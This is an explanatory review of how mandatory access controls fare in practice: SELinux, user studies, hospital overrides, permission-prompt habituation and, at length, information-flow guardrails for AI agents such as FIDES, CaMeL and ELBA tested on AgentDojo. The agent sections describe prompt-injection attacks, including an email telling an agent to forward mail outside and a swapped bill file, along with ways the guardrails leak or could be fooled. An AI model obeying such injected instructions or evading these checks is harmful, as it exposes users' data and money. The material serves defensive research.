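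Labels that follow data also caused trouble at Meta. Its engineers wrote in 2024 that when they combined data covered by several requirements, the labels conflicted in ways that were hard to resolve. They simplified the labels and separated the flows for different requirements. This is a company's description of its own system, without counts of refusals or exceptions. It supports only the conclusion that an organization can operate such a scheme across large systems if it controls all the programs and pays engineers to resolve each conflict.

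### Why the outcomes differ

Phone owners don't turn SELinux off because they have no setting to do so, but that doesn't explain why phones stay usable with it on. If the policy had kept breaking apps, manufacturers and developers would have pressed Google to loosen it, and Google did loosen it early on. When users can't turn SELinux off, the pressure moves to the people who write the policy. They may be better placed to respond, but they can also allow too much.

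The complexity of Android's policy grew exponentially throughout, by Im and colleagues' measure, so a smaller or simpler policy can't explain Android's success. A policy's size seems to do the most harm when the person whose action is blocked also has to understand the policy. On Android, specialists deal with most of the complexity before the phone is sold.

Some evidence suggests that administrators disable SELinux on servers because they don't understand it. In an informal poll at a hosting company, the staff who understood SELinux better were more likely to enable it, though the person who ran the poll called the sample far too small. But the Ctrl.blog writer had years of experience and still recommended permissive mode. Jon Masters, a Linux developer, had run Fedora 9 with SELinux enforcing for less than two weeks when a policy update took up about six hours of work. Masters (2008) then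 asked for an easier way to turn SELinux off, in *Request to re-add option to disable SELinux*. Understanding SELinux helps administrators find the cause of a problem faster, but it doesn't prevent someone else's update from creating the problem.

The variety of software looks more important. In *SELINUX*, a message from a veteran Linux developer, Cox (2010) argued that home users should no longer even notice SELinux, and that it became noticeable mainly in custom web and server work. Peltier's machines offer a small comparison, since the same administrator used SELinux on both servers and research desktops, and it stayed on only on the servers. Servers can evidently run with enforcement on. A phone is more predictable than either, because Google and the manufacturer choose its system software and apps have to work within fixed limits.

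It is hard to credit SELinux's success on phones to owner-set policy alone, because Google controls both the policy and most of what the policy has to anticipate. Red Hat and SUSE have roughly the first advantage without the second, since they write the policy for a server but let customers install anything. The best test would compare servers running the same standard software, some under a locked vendor policy and others under one that administrators can edit, and record the failures and added permissions in each group.

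The kind of label matters too. SELinux on servers and phones mostly uses types, which don't accumulate as a program reads data, so label creep can't explain the difference between them. But SELinux also includes an MLS policy, which Red Hat's guide warns is suited only to very narrow needs, "such as the military". Administrators who switch to it should expect many refusals that are hard to fix, and they shouldn't use it on a machine running the X Window System, a common basis for graphical desktops. The MLS policy also forbids programs from writing to a higher level, which Bell and LaPadula allowed. The mechanism and vendor are the same as for the ordinary server policy, so the additional trouble comes from the secrecy levels and their rules.

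Any list of schemes that lasted is a biased sample, because similar schemes may have failed without leaving a record. Still, in Android, Windows, mail guards and Policy Zones alike, someone with authority over the software dealt with most of the refusals in advance, by changing programs, restricting the job or giving up part of the rule. This makes any decay harder to see. One command shows that a server is in permissive mode, but a phone still shows as enforcing after its manufacturer has added a hundred unnecessary permissions.

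## Experiments on people who write policy, answer prompts or use overrides

People who turn off or bypass a security control may not understand its policy, may have stopped paying attention to its warnings, or may have decided that complying isn't worth the trouble. Clearer tools would help people who don't understand, and fewer prompts would help people who have stopped paying attention. Neither would do much for people who bear the burden of a rule while others get the benefit. Most studies of people writing policies, answering prompts and using overrides weren't designed to tell these three explanations apart.

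### Confining a browser and a Trojan horse

In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (2011), Schreuders, McGill and Payne tested whether people could write a policy for a program themselves. They recruited 46 people, mainly from an Australian university's IT students, a Linux user group and a security association, and analyzed the results of the 39 who finished. On average, participants rated their computer skill at 5.8 out of 7 but their knowledge of Linux at 3.5.

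Each participant used SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM in random order, with instruction videos and about an hour for each. AppArmor is a simpler form of MAC for Linux that lists, by location, the files each program may use. FBAC-LSM let users pick descriptions such as "Web Browser" or "Game" and worked out the detailed permissions from them. Participants did not know that one of the researchers had built FBAC-LSM.

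The first task was to restrict the Opera web browser while still letting it browse, chat and download files. The table combines the study's counts of policies written and policies that worked.

| Result for Opera | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 21 | 3 | 4 |
| Policy written but not enforced | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Policy enforced, but Opera would not run | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Policy enforced and Opera ran | 3 (10%) | 14 (37%) | 34 (87%) |
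| Participants counted | 31 | 38 | 39 |

The SELinux column leaves out seven participants whose virtual machines froze at startup, apparently because of rules they had written. If those participants count as failures, 3 of 38 succeeded, or 8%.

Thirteen participants wrote an SELinux or AppArmor policy but never switched it on, so it had no effect. SELinux's tool creates new policies in permissive mode, and the user has to edit a file and reload the policy to enforce it. AppArmor left a policy unenforced if the user closed its setup wizard in a certain way. Schreuders and colleagues thought many of these participants didn't realize the program they were trying to restrict was still unrestricted. Some permissive settings on real machines may also be accidents.

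The other task was to confine a Tetris-like game that came from an untrustworthy website. The researchers had turned the game into a simulated Trojan horse, which tried to read passwords and change system settings while the participant played. To build a policy with AppArmor, the user runs the program and then allows or denies each action that AppArmor recorded.

Of the participants who enforced an AppArmor policy for the game, 74% let it open the file that holds the system's scrambled passwords, and 68% gave it unrestricted network access. With FBAC-LSM, 6% exposed the password file. Some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious in AppArmor's list.

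Several participants said they approved these requests without knowing enough to judge them, relying on AppArmor's severity ratings, which were often missing. Others clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which probably explains why participants took 29 minutes on average with AppArmor, compared with 40 with FBAC-LSM and 45 with SELinux.

Careless approval did less harm with Opera, which behaved normally while AppArmor was observing it. Among participants who enforced a policy with both systems, AppArmor policies let Opera reach 4.7 sensitive resources on average, compared with 7.8 for FBAC-LSM, though many of the AppArmor policies also stopped Opera from running. A policy learned from a program's behavior is therefore only as safe as that behavior, and audit2allow has the same weakness on a server under attack.

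The study provides little evidence about how often experienced administrators fail with SELinux, because most participants were new to it and writing a policy from nothing is harder than relabeling a web directory. The tools also date from around 2009. The comparison with FBAC-LSM needs some caution because its co-creator helped design the tasks. FBAC-LSM's success also depended on a specialist having already described what browsers and games need, and the specialist's browser description mistakenly gave Opera access to Firefox's settings.

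Fedora's SELinux policy already contained rules for this game, which kept new rules from taking effect and didn't stop the Trojan horse's attacks. SELinux's command-line tools reported the conflict, but most participants didn't notice it because the output was so hard to understand. The researchers had chosen the program, written the instructions and studied this kind of software for years, but they also missed the conflict during setup, a pilot study and most of the sessions. They had to discard 22 participants' SELinux results for the game.

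### Elevation prompts in Windows

User Account Control, part of Windows since Vista, gives people a smaller decision. Even someone logged in as an administrator runs most programs with ordinary permissions, and Windows shows a prompt when a program requests administrative ones. Approving the prompt is called elevation, and it moves the program from Medium to High integrity.

In *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied and interviewed 45 users of Windows Vista and Windows 7. They found that 69% did not use User Account Control correctly. All 45 worked in administrator accounts, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of less powerful accounts or the risks of powerful ones. Participants did know that less powerful accounts stop people from doing things.

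The sample is small, so the 69% could easily be off by ten percentage points even for similar users. Working in an administrator account also doesn't show that someone rejected the safer option, because Windows makes the first account on a computer an administrator account. The interviews are more informative. People who know how a restriction inconveniences them but not what it protects them from have good reason, as far as they can tell, to avoid it. They look like people who have weighed the inconvenience against the protection and rejected the restriction, but learning what it protects them from might change their minds.

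### Hospital overrides that became routine

Hospital record systems usually grant access according to a person's role, and many add an override, which staff call "breaking the glass", for cases the rules did not foresee. A doctor who needs the record of a patient outside their usual responsibilities can open it by giving a reason, and the system logs the event for a later audit. A rule that users can override isn't mandatory in Biba's sense, but the override serves the same purpose as exemptions in MAC systems.

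Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that used such overrides extensively. They found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The hospital relied on later checks instead of blocking access, but auditing the overrides for misuse was not feasible because the log was huge and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list.

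*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of ways to monitor hospital staff, cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. About 45% of users did so.

Logs record real work rather than laboratory tasks, but they can't show whether a particular override was necessary, and many probably were. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules and that clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis. When staff gave informative reasons for an override, Rostad and Edsberg could use those reasons to work out how the system might meet the same needs without one. A high override rate is therefore better evidence of poorly fitting rules than of careless staff.

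Nurses can override a hospital medicine cabinet to take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, links frequent overrides to queues, poor training and confusion about when overrides are allowed. Training should reduce the confusion but won't shorten the queues. One proposed remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions on time, so that nurses need fewer overrides.

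### Rules that look different at the bedside

Letting clinicians write the rules may not spare hospitals this trouble. In *Access Control Hygiene and the Empathy Gap in Medical IT*, Wang, Smith and Gettinger tested whether medical staff judge a rule the same way in the abstract as when it affects them. They randomly divided 164 staff at a teaching hospital, including doctors, nurses and administrators, into two groups. One group answered 13 general questions about what people in certain roles should be allowed to do. The other answered the same questions, reworded to place them in the situation. Both groups used a scale from 1 (restrictive) to 5 (open).

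The groups differed on nine questions. People who imagined themselves in the situation wanted looser access on seven of them and tighter access on the other two, both of which concerned people who weren't medical staff. So clinicians in a meeting can approve a rule that similar clinicians on the ward would want to break, even though nobody has misunderstood it. Wang and colleagues concluded that involving users in writing policy may not be enough, and suggested asking policymakers "should I be allowed to do this right now?"

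The survey measured opinions about imaginary cases, so it can't show how often anyone would break a rule. Testing 13 questions separately also makes chance findings more likely. Three of the nine differences, including one of the two in the tighter direction, would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

Organizations also choose how many prompts people see. Some health systems make clinicians break the glass to open the record of any patient who is also an employee. The American Medical Association (AMA) recommends requiring this only for employees who have asked for it, so that clinicians lose less time. The AMA represents the people who lose that time, but its proposal would still keep the prompt for employees who want the protection.

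### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest of these experiments involved Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, which can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

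Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. It is less certain that the figure applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people who know a session is a test may assume that nothing in it can do harm. Being watched could also have made them more careful than usual, so the setting could have biased the result in either direction.

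Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it published the trial to justify making its automated reviewer the default. Anthropic does not list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. In the comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agreed that people who must constantly approve actions will not do it safely, but wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim by Anthropic about prompt injection.

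Refusals could have fallen from 17% to 5% even if nobody's attention had changed. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late, or whether its timing was random. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts before it appeared, the late group would contain more hasty people and so refuse less often.

### What repetition does and does not explain

Habituation means that people respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequences. If it causes bad approvals, people should answer their first prompts well and later ones worse. The decline in Anthropic's trial fits this pattern, but it explains only about 36 of the 910 bad approvals. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate of 17%, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143. The remaining approvals may have come from testers who were already habituated, since programmers see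 many such prompts at work, or from testers who didn't recognize the danger or didn't care about it in a test.

A decline may also reflect a sensible choice rather than habituation. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that commands are usually harmless, and may decide to spend less time on them. Suppose that reading a prompt carefully takes 10 seconds and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful reader then spends almost three hours for each dangerous command caught. If the user would lose one hour of work from the damage and the employer would lose 100, careful reading is worthwhile for the two together but not for the user alone.

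This is the reverse of overclassification, where the clerk is too cautious because the burden falls on colleagues. In the hospital overrides, the harms and benefits also fall largely on different people. A strict rule delays the clinician and may harm the patient being treated, while much of the benefit goes to other patients whose records stay private. Unlike the user in the example, though, a clinician who breaks such a rule may be right to do so, even counting everyone's interests.

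The best evidence that people don't understand comes from the Trojan horse task. Participants knew the game might be malicious, had plenty of time and had the task of restricting it, yet most AppArmor policies still exposed the password file. But some participants rushed through the requests, so it is hard to say how many would have recognized the danger if they had looked.

A trial like Anthropic's could separate the explanations if researchers randomly chose when the dangerous command appeared, paid some testers a bonus for catching it, and afterwards asked everyone to explain what it would have done. Testers who could explain the command but approved it anyway did not lack understanding. If the bonus made testers refuse the command even after 50 prompts, those without a bonus could have stayed attentive but lacked a reason to. If the bonus worked well early in the session but made no difference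 late in it, habituation would be the better explanation.

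## Benchmark tests of AI agents with labelled context

A guardrail that labels an agent's context refuses any action the labels forbid, however persuasive an injected instruction is, so it doesn't depend on anyone reading prompts carefully. Like other forms of mandatory access control, it also refuses some harmless actions. Researchers can measure both effects by running an agent on the same tasks with the guardrail's checks on and off.

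### How FIDES works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a research system from Microsoft built around the loop that most agents use. A language model called the planner requests a tool call, such as a mailbox search, reads the result in the conversation (the agent's context) and chooses its next step.

FIDES gives all data an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label that lists who may read it. The user's request starts out trusted and public. A web search returns untrusted public text, while a search of a company database might return trusted text that only five people may read. A tool can also label parts of a single result separately, so an email's text can be untrusted while the mail server's timestamp is trusted.

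When FIDES combines data, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read it. The list of permitted readers therefore shrinks, as it did on ADEPT-50.

Before every tool call, software outside the model checks the call's labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. A tool with serious consequences, such as one that pays a bill, may run only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of tool or its settings. A tool that sends data may run only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. Designers can relax these rules, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted message text.

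### One task under plain tracking and under FIDES

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One email, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Costa and colleagues compare FIDES with plain taint tracking, which adds every tool result directly to the conversation and labels the conversation with the join of all the labels in it.

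| Step | Plain taint tracking | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| User makes the request | Conversation is trusted | Conversation is trusted |
| Agent fetches the emails | Text enters the conversation, which becomes untrusted | Text goes into a hidden variable, and the conversation stays trusted |
| Agent summarizes them | The planner writes the summary | A second model writes it into another hidden variable |
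| Agent sends the summary | Refused, because the planner chose this call after reading untrusted text | Allowed, because the planner chose the tool and recipient from the user's request alone |

Plain tracking stops the attack, because the agent can't send anything to anyone after it has read the emails. It would also stop the summary, even if every email were harmless. The planner can't make the label trusted again later in the conversation.

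FIDES hides a result from the planner only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. It stores the hidden result in a variable, a named container whose contents the planner can't see. If the task is to summarize emails and send the summary, for example, a second model reads the emails. This model has no tools, so an injected instruction can't make it send or delete anything. Its summary inherits the emails' labels, and the planner passes the summary to the sending tool by name without seeing it.

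The secrecy rule may still block the summary. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If one of the emails went only to the user and a colleague, the manager isn't a permitted reader of the summary. A designer can drop the secrecy rule for calls that no untrusted data influenced, assuming that the user meant to share the information. The user's request then declassifies it.

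FIDES also doesn't guarantee that the summary is accurate. The attacker could use the email to tell the second model to write an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver that summary to the right person.

Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that an email proposes, the planner's next step depends on whether the email proposes one. The planner can read the text by opening its variable, but the conversation then takes that variable's label. FIDES therefore lets the planner restrict the second model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a short list. A policy can accept such an answer because the answer has no room for an injected instruction. If the answer is "yes", the planner has the second model put the meeting's details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar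 tool.

A yes-or-no answer still carries one bit that an attacker may control, and ten such answers can carry any of 1,024 messages. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it. FIDES also does not track implicit flows, so someone who sees which tools an agent calls may infer some of what it read. Blocking those flows would have stopped the agent from taking almost any outside action after it read a secret.

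### CaMeL and Language-Based Agent Control

FIDES builds on the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, another design from 2025, has the privileged model write a whole program before it sees any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks labels. An injected email can change the values in the program but can't add a step to it.

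In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Its interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so a program can reveal a secret by skipping a line, as in the example with h and l. CaMeL also lets its model try again after an error, but does not track this retry loop. Whether a check blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry may leak one bit, and enough retries can leak the whole secret.

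Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) return to floating labels in *Language-Based Agent Control*. In their system, ELBA, the agent writes its actions as short programs in Haskell, a language whose types specify what effects a program may have, and a type checker rejects unsuitable programs before they run. ELBA tracks labels with LIO, an older Haskell library that gives each computation a label and updates it with every read. Zhou and colleagues' policy lowers a model's privileges to those of the least trusted source it has read, as in Biba's low-water mark. If a program fetches an untrusted web page and then tries to write to the user, LIO stops it.

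An ELBA agent can avoid getting stuck by running part of its work in isolation. If it needs a message based on untrusted text, it can start a subagent to read the text and write the message. The subagent's label changes as it reads, but the main agent receives the message sealed and keeps its own label. The main agent can then pass the sealed message to a sending tool that checks the recipient and contents. This is the old remedy of opening a restricted file in a separate session. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent can still use any tools its lowered label permits. An ELBA agent can also read something and then decide what to do next, which CaMeL's planner cannot do. This flexibility makes ELBA slower, and it took about three times as long as CaMeL on the same benchmark.

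Other recent designs keep the rule that labels accumulate. *SPA* (2026) is meant for agents that persist between requests. It labels a quarantined model's output with the join of the labels on its inputs and on the conditions that led to the call, so an attacker can't remove the untrusted label from text by having a model rewrite it. In *APPA* (2026), a session's label moves in only one direction, but the system can also work with tools that nobody has labeled yet.

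### Why a language model's output takes every label

In an ordinary program, a checker can often determine that an input is irrelevant. For example, if a line sets c to a + b, the value of d has no effect on c. A language model has no such lines. It computes each piece of output using attention, which takes a weighted mix of the earlier text. Standard attention gives every earlier piece of text a weight above zero, so a checker cannot use the weights to show that an input had no influence.

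*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. The paper calls the result label explosion, in which every item ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Suppose an agent has read a calendar, a web page and a payroll file, and the user asks what time lunch is. The answer probably depends only on the calendar, but the system must also label it untrusted because of the web page and restricted because of the payroll file.

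Labelling the conversation in smaller pieces doesn't help once the model reads them together. FIDES, CaMeL and ELBA are therefore all designed to control what the model reads before it chooses an action.

### AgentDojo results from 2025

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which test whether hidden instructions can make the agent do something for an attacker. Costa and colleagues ran most of their tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now far out of date.

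With no defense, the basic agent carried out 152 injected attacks. FIDES with its policy checks off allowed 21, because the planner could open hidden variables and follow the instructions in them. With the checks on, neither plain tracking nor FIDES allowed any attack that broke the policy.

The table gives the percentage of user tasks each agent completed when no attack was present. "Basic" is an agent without hidden variables. When the checks are on, it uses plain taint tracking.

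| Suite | Basic, checks off | Basic, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

The basic agent completed half as many tasks with plain tracking. This drop is probably the study's closest measure of label creep, because the tasks and the model stayed the same and nobody was attacking. Turning on FIDES's checks lowered its completion rate by only about 11 percentage points. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than plain tracking with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

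But FIDES also made the agent's work harder. With the checks off and GPT-4o as the model, its completion rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the basic agent's, often because the planner mixed up variable names or did not use the second model. With o1, the gap shrank to 6.3 points. Better models can therefore recover much of the loss from complexity, but less of the loss from refusals unless they find a permitted way to do the task.

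The averages also hide large differences between suites. Travel tasks mostly use tools that untrusted text may influence, so plain tracking did no harm there, and hiding data only hindered the agent. In banking, many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count these refusals as intended, since a stranger could have changed the file, but the user's bill still goes unpaid.

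Some of the completed tasks are doubtful too. Costa and colleagues tested a version of FIDES that could neither open a variable nor ask the second model about it. Every travel task requires one or the other, yet this version completed 43% of them, because it sometimes guessed correctly, some tasks required the agent to do nothing, and the benchmark's scoring missed some errors. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Without looking at the hidden descriptions, it judged a payment suspicious by its size and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success.

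### Results with 2026 models

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA and CaMeL on the Slack suite's 21 tasks with four models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The table pools each study's results across models and again covers runs without attacks.

| System | Suite | Checks off | Checks on |
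|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA | Slack | 64 of 84 (76%) | 37 of 84 (44%) |
| CaMeL | Slack | 61 of 84 (73%) | 20 of 84 (24%) |
| CaMeL | Banking | 66 of 96 (69%) | 36 of 96 (38%) |
| Randori | Banking | Always on | 103 of 144 (72%) |

Task completion fell sharply with every model that ran ELBA or CaMeL, including the newer ones. On the banking tasks, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two quite different models, which suggests that the policy, rather than the model, set the limit. The percentages are uncertain because the suites are small. Garby and colleagues' margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more either way.

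The benchmark's standard attacks now rarely succeed. All four models in Zhou and colleagues' study resisted all 105 combinations of Slack task and attack, even without policies, so these attacks can't show whether the models need a guardrail. But real attackers adapt, and Zhou and colleagues cite an OpenAI red-teaming system that consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses.

One test simulated a successful attacker by changing ELBA so that any subagent that read an injected instruction received it as its actual task. With this change but no policies, the four models resisted between 58% and 84% of 735 attacks. With policies, all of them resisted every attack, but they completed only 40% to 48% of the user tasks, compared with 67% to 76% without policies. This is strong evidence that the labels work even when a model is compromised, but it provides little evidence about how often an attacker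 would manage to compromise one.

Many of the blocked attacks could be stopped without labels. Garby and colleagues divided the banking suite's 144 pairs of task and attack into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool that the program for the user's task would never call, so writing the program before reading any data usually defeats the attack. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels. This division has exceptions. When a task required CaMeL to follow a file's instructions exactly, its model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool. With the checks off, CaMeL then carried out an injected instruction in the file.

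### Exceptions that bring tasks back

Randori kept its completion rate high partly because it can endorse data. Before its planner reads an untrusted value, it may write an explicit step into its program that treats that value as trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability from two of the models, their combined completion fell from 67 to 56 of 96 runs. The affected tasks included several that require the agent to read an untrusted file and act on it.

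Endorsement also caused the only successful attacks on Randori, which occurred in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request. Without endorsement, the labels would have blocked both the attack and the genuine payment, because labels record where an instruction came from and both bills came from the same file. Telling the bills apart requires knowing what the user owes.

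Another approach is to ask the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planner is given the policies and the current label. The planner can look for a plan that avoids a refusal, and it asks the user to endorse data when it can't find one. If it opens a single variable without endorsement, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and hiding the other variables no longer helps. How well this works depends on how carefully users answer.

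For secrets, a narrow comparison can decide whether to allow an exception. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which intercepts every attempt to write or share data. Where necessary, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed text to check whether the text reveals them. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so a correspondent can't use the conversation to manipulate it. FlowSeal's leak rate was between 0% and 3.3% across the tests, and it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The model can still misjudge whether the text reveals a secret.

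### How much of the labeling is unnecessary

More accurate tracking could prevent some refusals. How many depends on how often a model's output uses each of its inputs. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this for calls to language models in open-source programs. These programs fill slots in a prompt with data, such as a customer's question or a retrieved document. Three AI models judged whether each output visibly reflected each input, including cases where an input only determined a decision. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and agreed with the models fairly well.

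Across programs from 2,103 groups of related code repositories, 12% to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output because the model ignored them, couldn't use them or refused the request. So about 87% of the labels that safe tracking copies to an output belong there. By contrast, King and colleagues found that 82% of the checker's alarms for ordinary programs were false, although the two studies counted different things.

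The result limits what better tracking can do. If a call has one restricted input, even a perfect tracker would lift the restriction on the output only about 13% of the time. With two restricted inputs, both would have to be unused, which would happen in about 1.7% of calls (0.13 × 0.13) if their chances were independent. Most restricted outputs would stay restricted because they contain something from a restricted source. Only an endorsement, a declassification or a different way of splitting up the work could help with those.

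The 12% to 14% figure may be too low for agents, especially in long sessions, because an agent's context may contain more unused material than these prompts do. A programmer puts a slot in a prompt because the model is supposed to use it, whereas an agent accumulates search results and old messages irrelevant to its next action. Xu and colleagues also couldn't record real use, so they had an AI model reconstruct the data in the slots from the surrounding code. They used small open models to generate the outputs.

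Xu and colleagues also tested their tool, Sightline, on recordings of an agent based on Qwen3-8B working on AgentDojo tasks under attack. They examined 120 tool calls from 106 task runs. Sightline removed 50% of the labels that came from unused inputs. Its miss rate, the share of used inputs whose labels it wrongly removed, was 3.9% when averaged across runs.

### Pruning labels by influence

Sightline is one of several methods that estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. A simple method removes an input and checks whether the model still assigns a high probability to its original answer. This fails if the same information appears twice, because removing one copy changes nothing. When Xu and colleagues inserted two extra copies of an input, the removal test did little better than chance with some models.

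Other methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Their signal contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to its chosen word. If p is 0.999, this factor is 0.001, so the signal almost vanishes even though the input may have determined the answer. Such confidence is common. For Qwen3-8B, p was above 0.99 in one output out of five.

Sightline records how much attention the model gives each input and learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. A model can give an input a lot of attention without using it, and Xu and colleagues proved mathematically that an input with very little attention can still determine the output. They therefore use past examples to set a cut-off at which the tool misses a chosen fraction of real flows. The table shows how many unnecessary labels each method pruned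 when set to miss about 1% of real flows, with ranges across four models.

| Method | Evidence | Unnecessary labels pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | Learned patterns of attention | 44–66% |
| RTBAS | Attention combined with sensitivity | 15–29% |
| AttnTrace | Attention | 22–27% |
| Replacement | Effect of swapping the input for another | 15–22% |
| Removal | Effect of deleting the input | 13–19% |
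| GIF | Sensitivity to small changes | 1–12% |

Sightline is clearly the most accurate of these, though Xu and colleagues wrote their own versions of the rival methods. The improvement is modest in absolute terms. Of every 100 labels, 13 are unnecessary, and pruning 44% to 66% of those 13 removes about 6 to 9 and leaves more than 90.

Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar answer, then generates the answer again from that set alone. The new answer can't copy anything from the omitted messages, though the choice of messages may still depend on them.

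*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests soft labels, which would record how much of an output's information came from each source, such as 90% from the calendar and 1% from a web page. But a policy check has to allow or refuse the action, so someone must decide how much untrusted influence to accept. The amount of information is also a poor guide to the harm, because a web page can change "reject" to "approve" on a large payment by contributing one bit.

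### What a missed flow costs

An unnecessary label may stop a harmless task or make the user approve it. If the system misses a flow, the output lacks the label of data that affected it, so an injected instruction may pass as the user's own. If that output is saved to the agent's memory without the label, the agent may trust it in later sessions too.

A 3.9% miss rate means about one miss in every 26 real flows sampled this way. Most real flows don't carry an attack, so not every miss is dangerous. In Xu and colleagues' test, a policy that blocked actions with untrusted labels stopped all 34 attack calls after Sightline pruned the labels. But 34 calls is a small sample, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%.

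The stated miss rate also holds only if new calls resemble the ones Xu and colleagues used to set the cut-off, and an attacker can choose text that doesn't. An attacker who knows which attention patterns lead Sightline to treat text as unused could look for an instruction that the model follows while showing those patterns. Safe merging doesn't have this weakness, because it never drops a label. Pruning therefore seems better suited to mistakes and ordinary leaks than to determined attackers, at least until someone has tested it against attacks designed to fool it.

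### Splitting work among several agents

Separate agents can keep labels apart, as separate sessions do. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how much this helps. It represents each task as a set of tool calls, some of which depend on the results of others, and divides the calls among several agents. Some calls introduce a sensitive label. An agent that receives or passes on sensitive data keeps the label for the rest of the task. The paper measures the loss as the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one.

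How the agents were arranged mattered because an agent that only relays data also takes on its label. When four of the 20 tool calls were sensitive, sending messages through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points to the loss, compared with letting all agents contact each other directly. Connecting the agents in a ring added about 3 points. The added loss grew as tasks lengthened from 4 to 20 tool calls, so short tests may underestimate it.

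Using more agents reduced the loss, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But linking every agent directly to every other takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty, and each link is another channel to monitor. Even the best arrangement left some loss, because a task that needs sensitive data must use it somewhere. Gregory and colleagues concluded that better system design can't replace declassification.

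The simulation contained no language model and no real policy. It counted calls made under a sensitive label, and a real policy would allow many of them. Its percentages are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how much work would be blocked.

### Sessions, memory and policy authors

AgentDojo tests one task at a time, so an agent never carries a label from one task to the next. A personal assistant that keeps one conversation open all day would carry labels over constantly. Starting a new conversation for each task would clear the labels, but it would also discard what the agent had learned.

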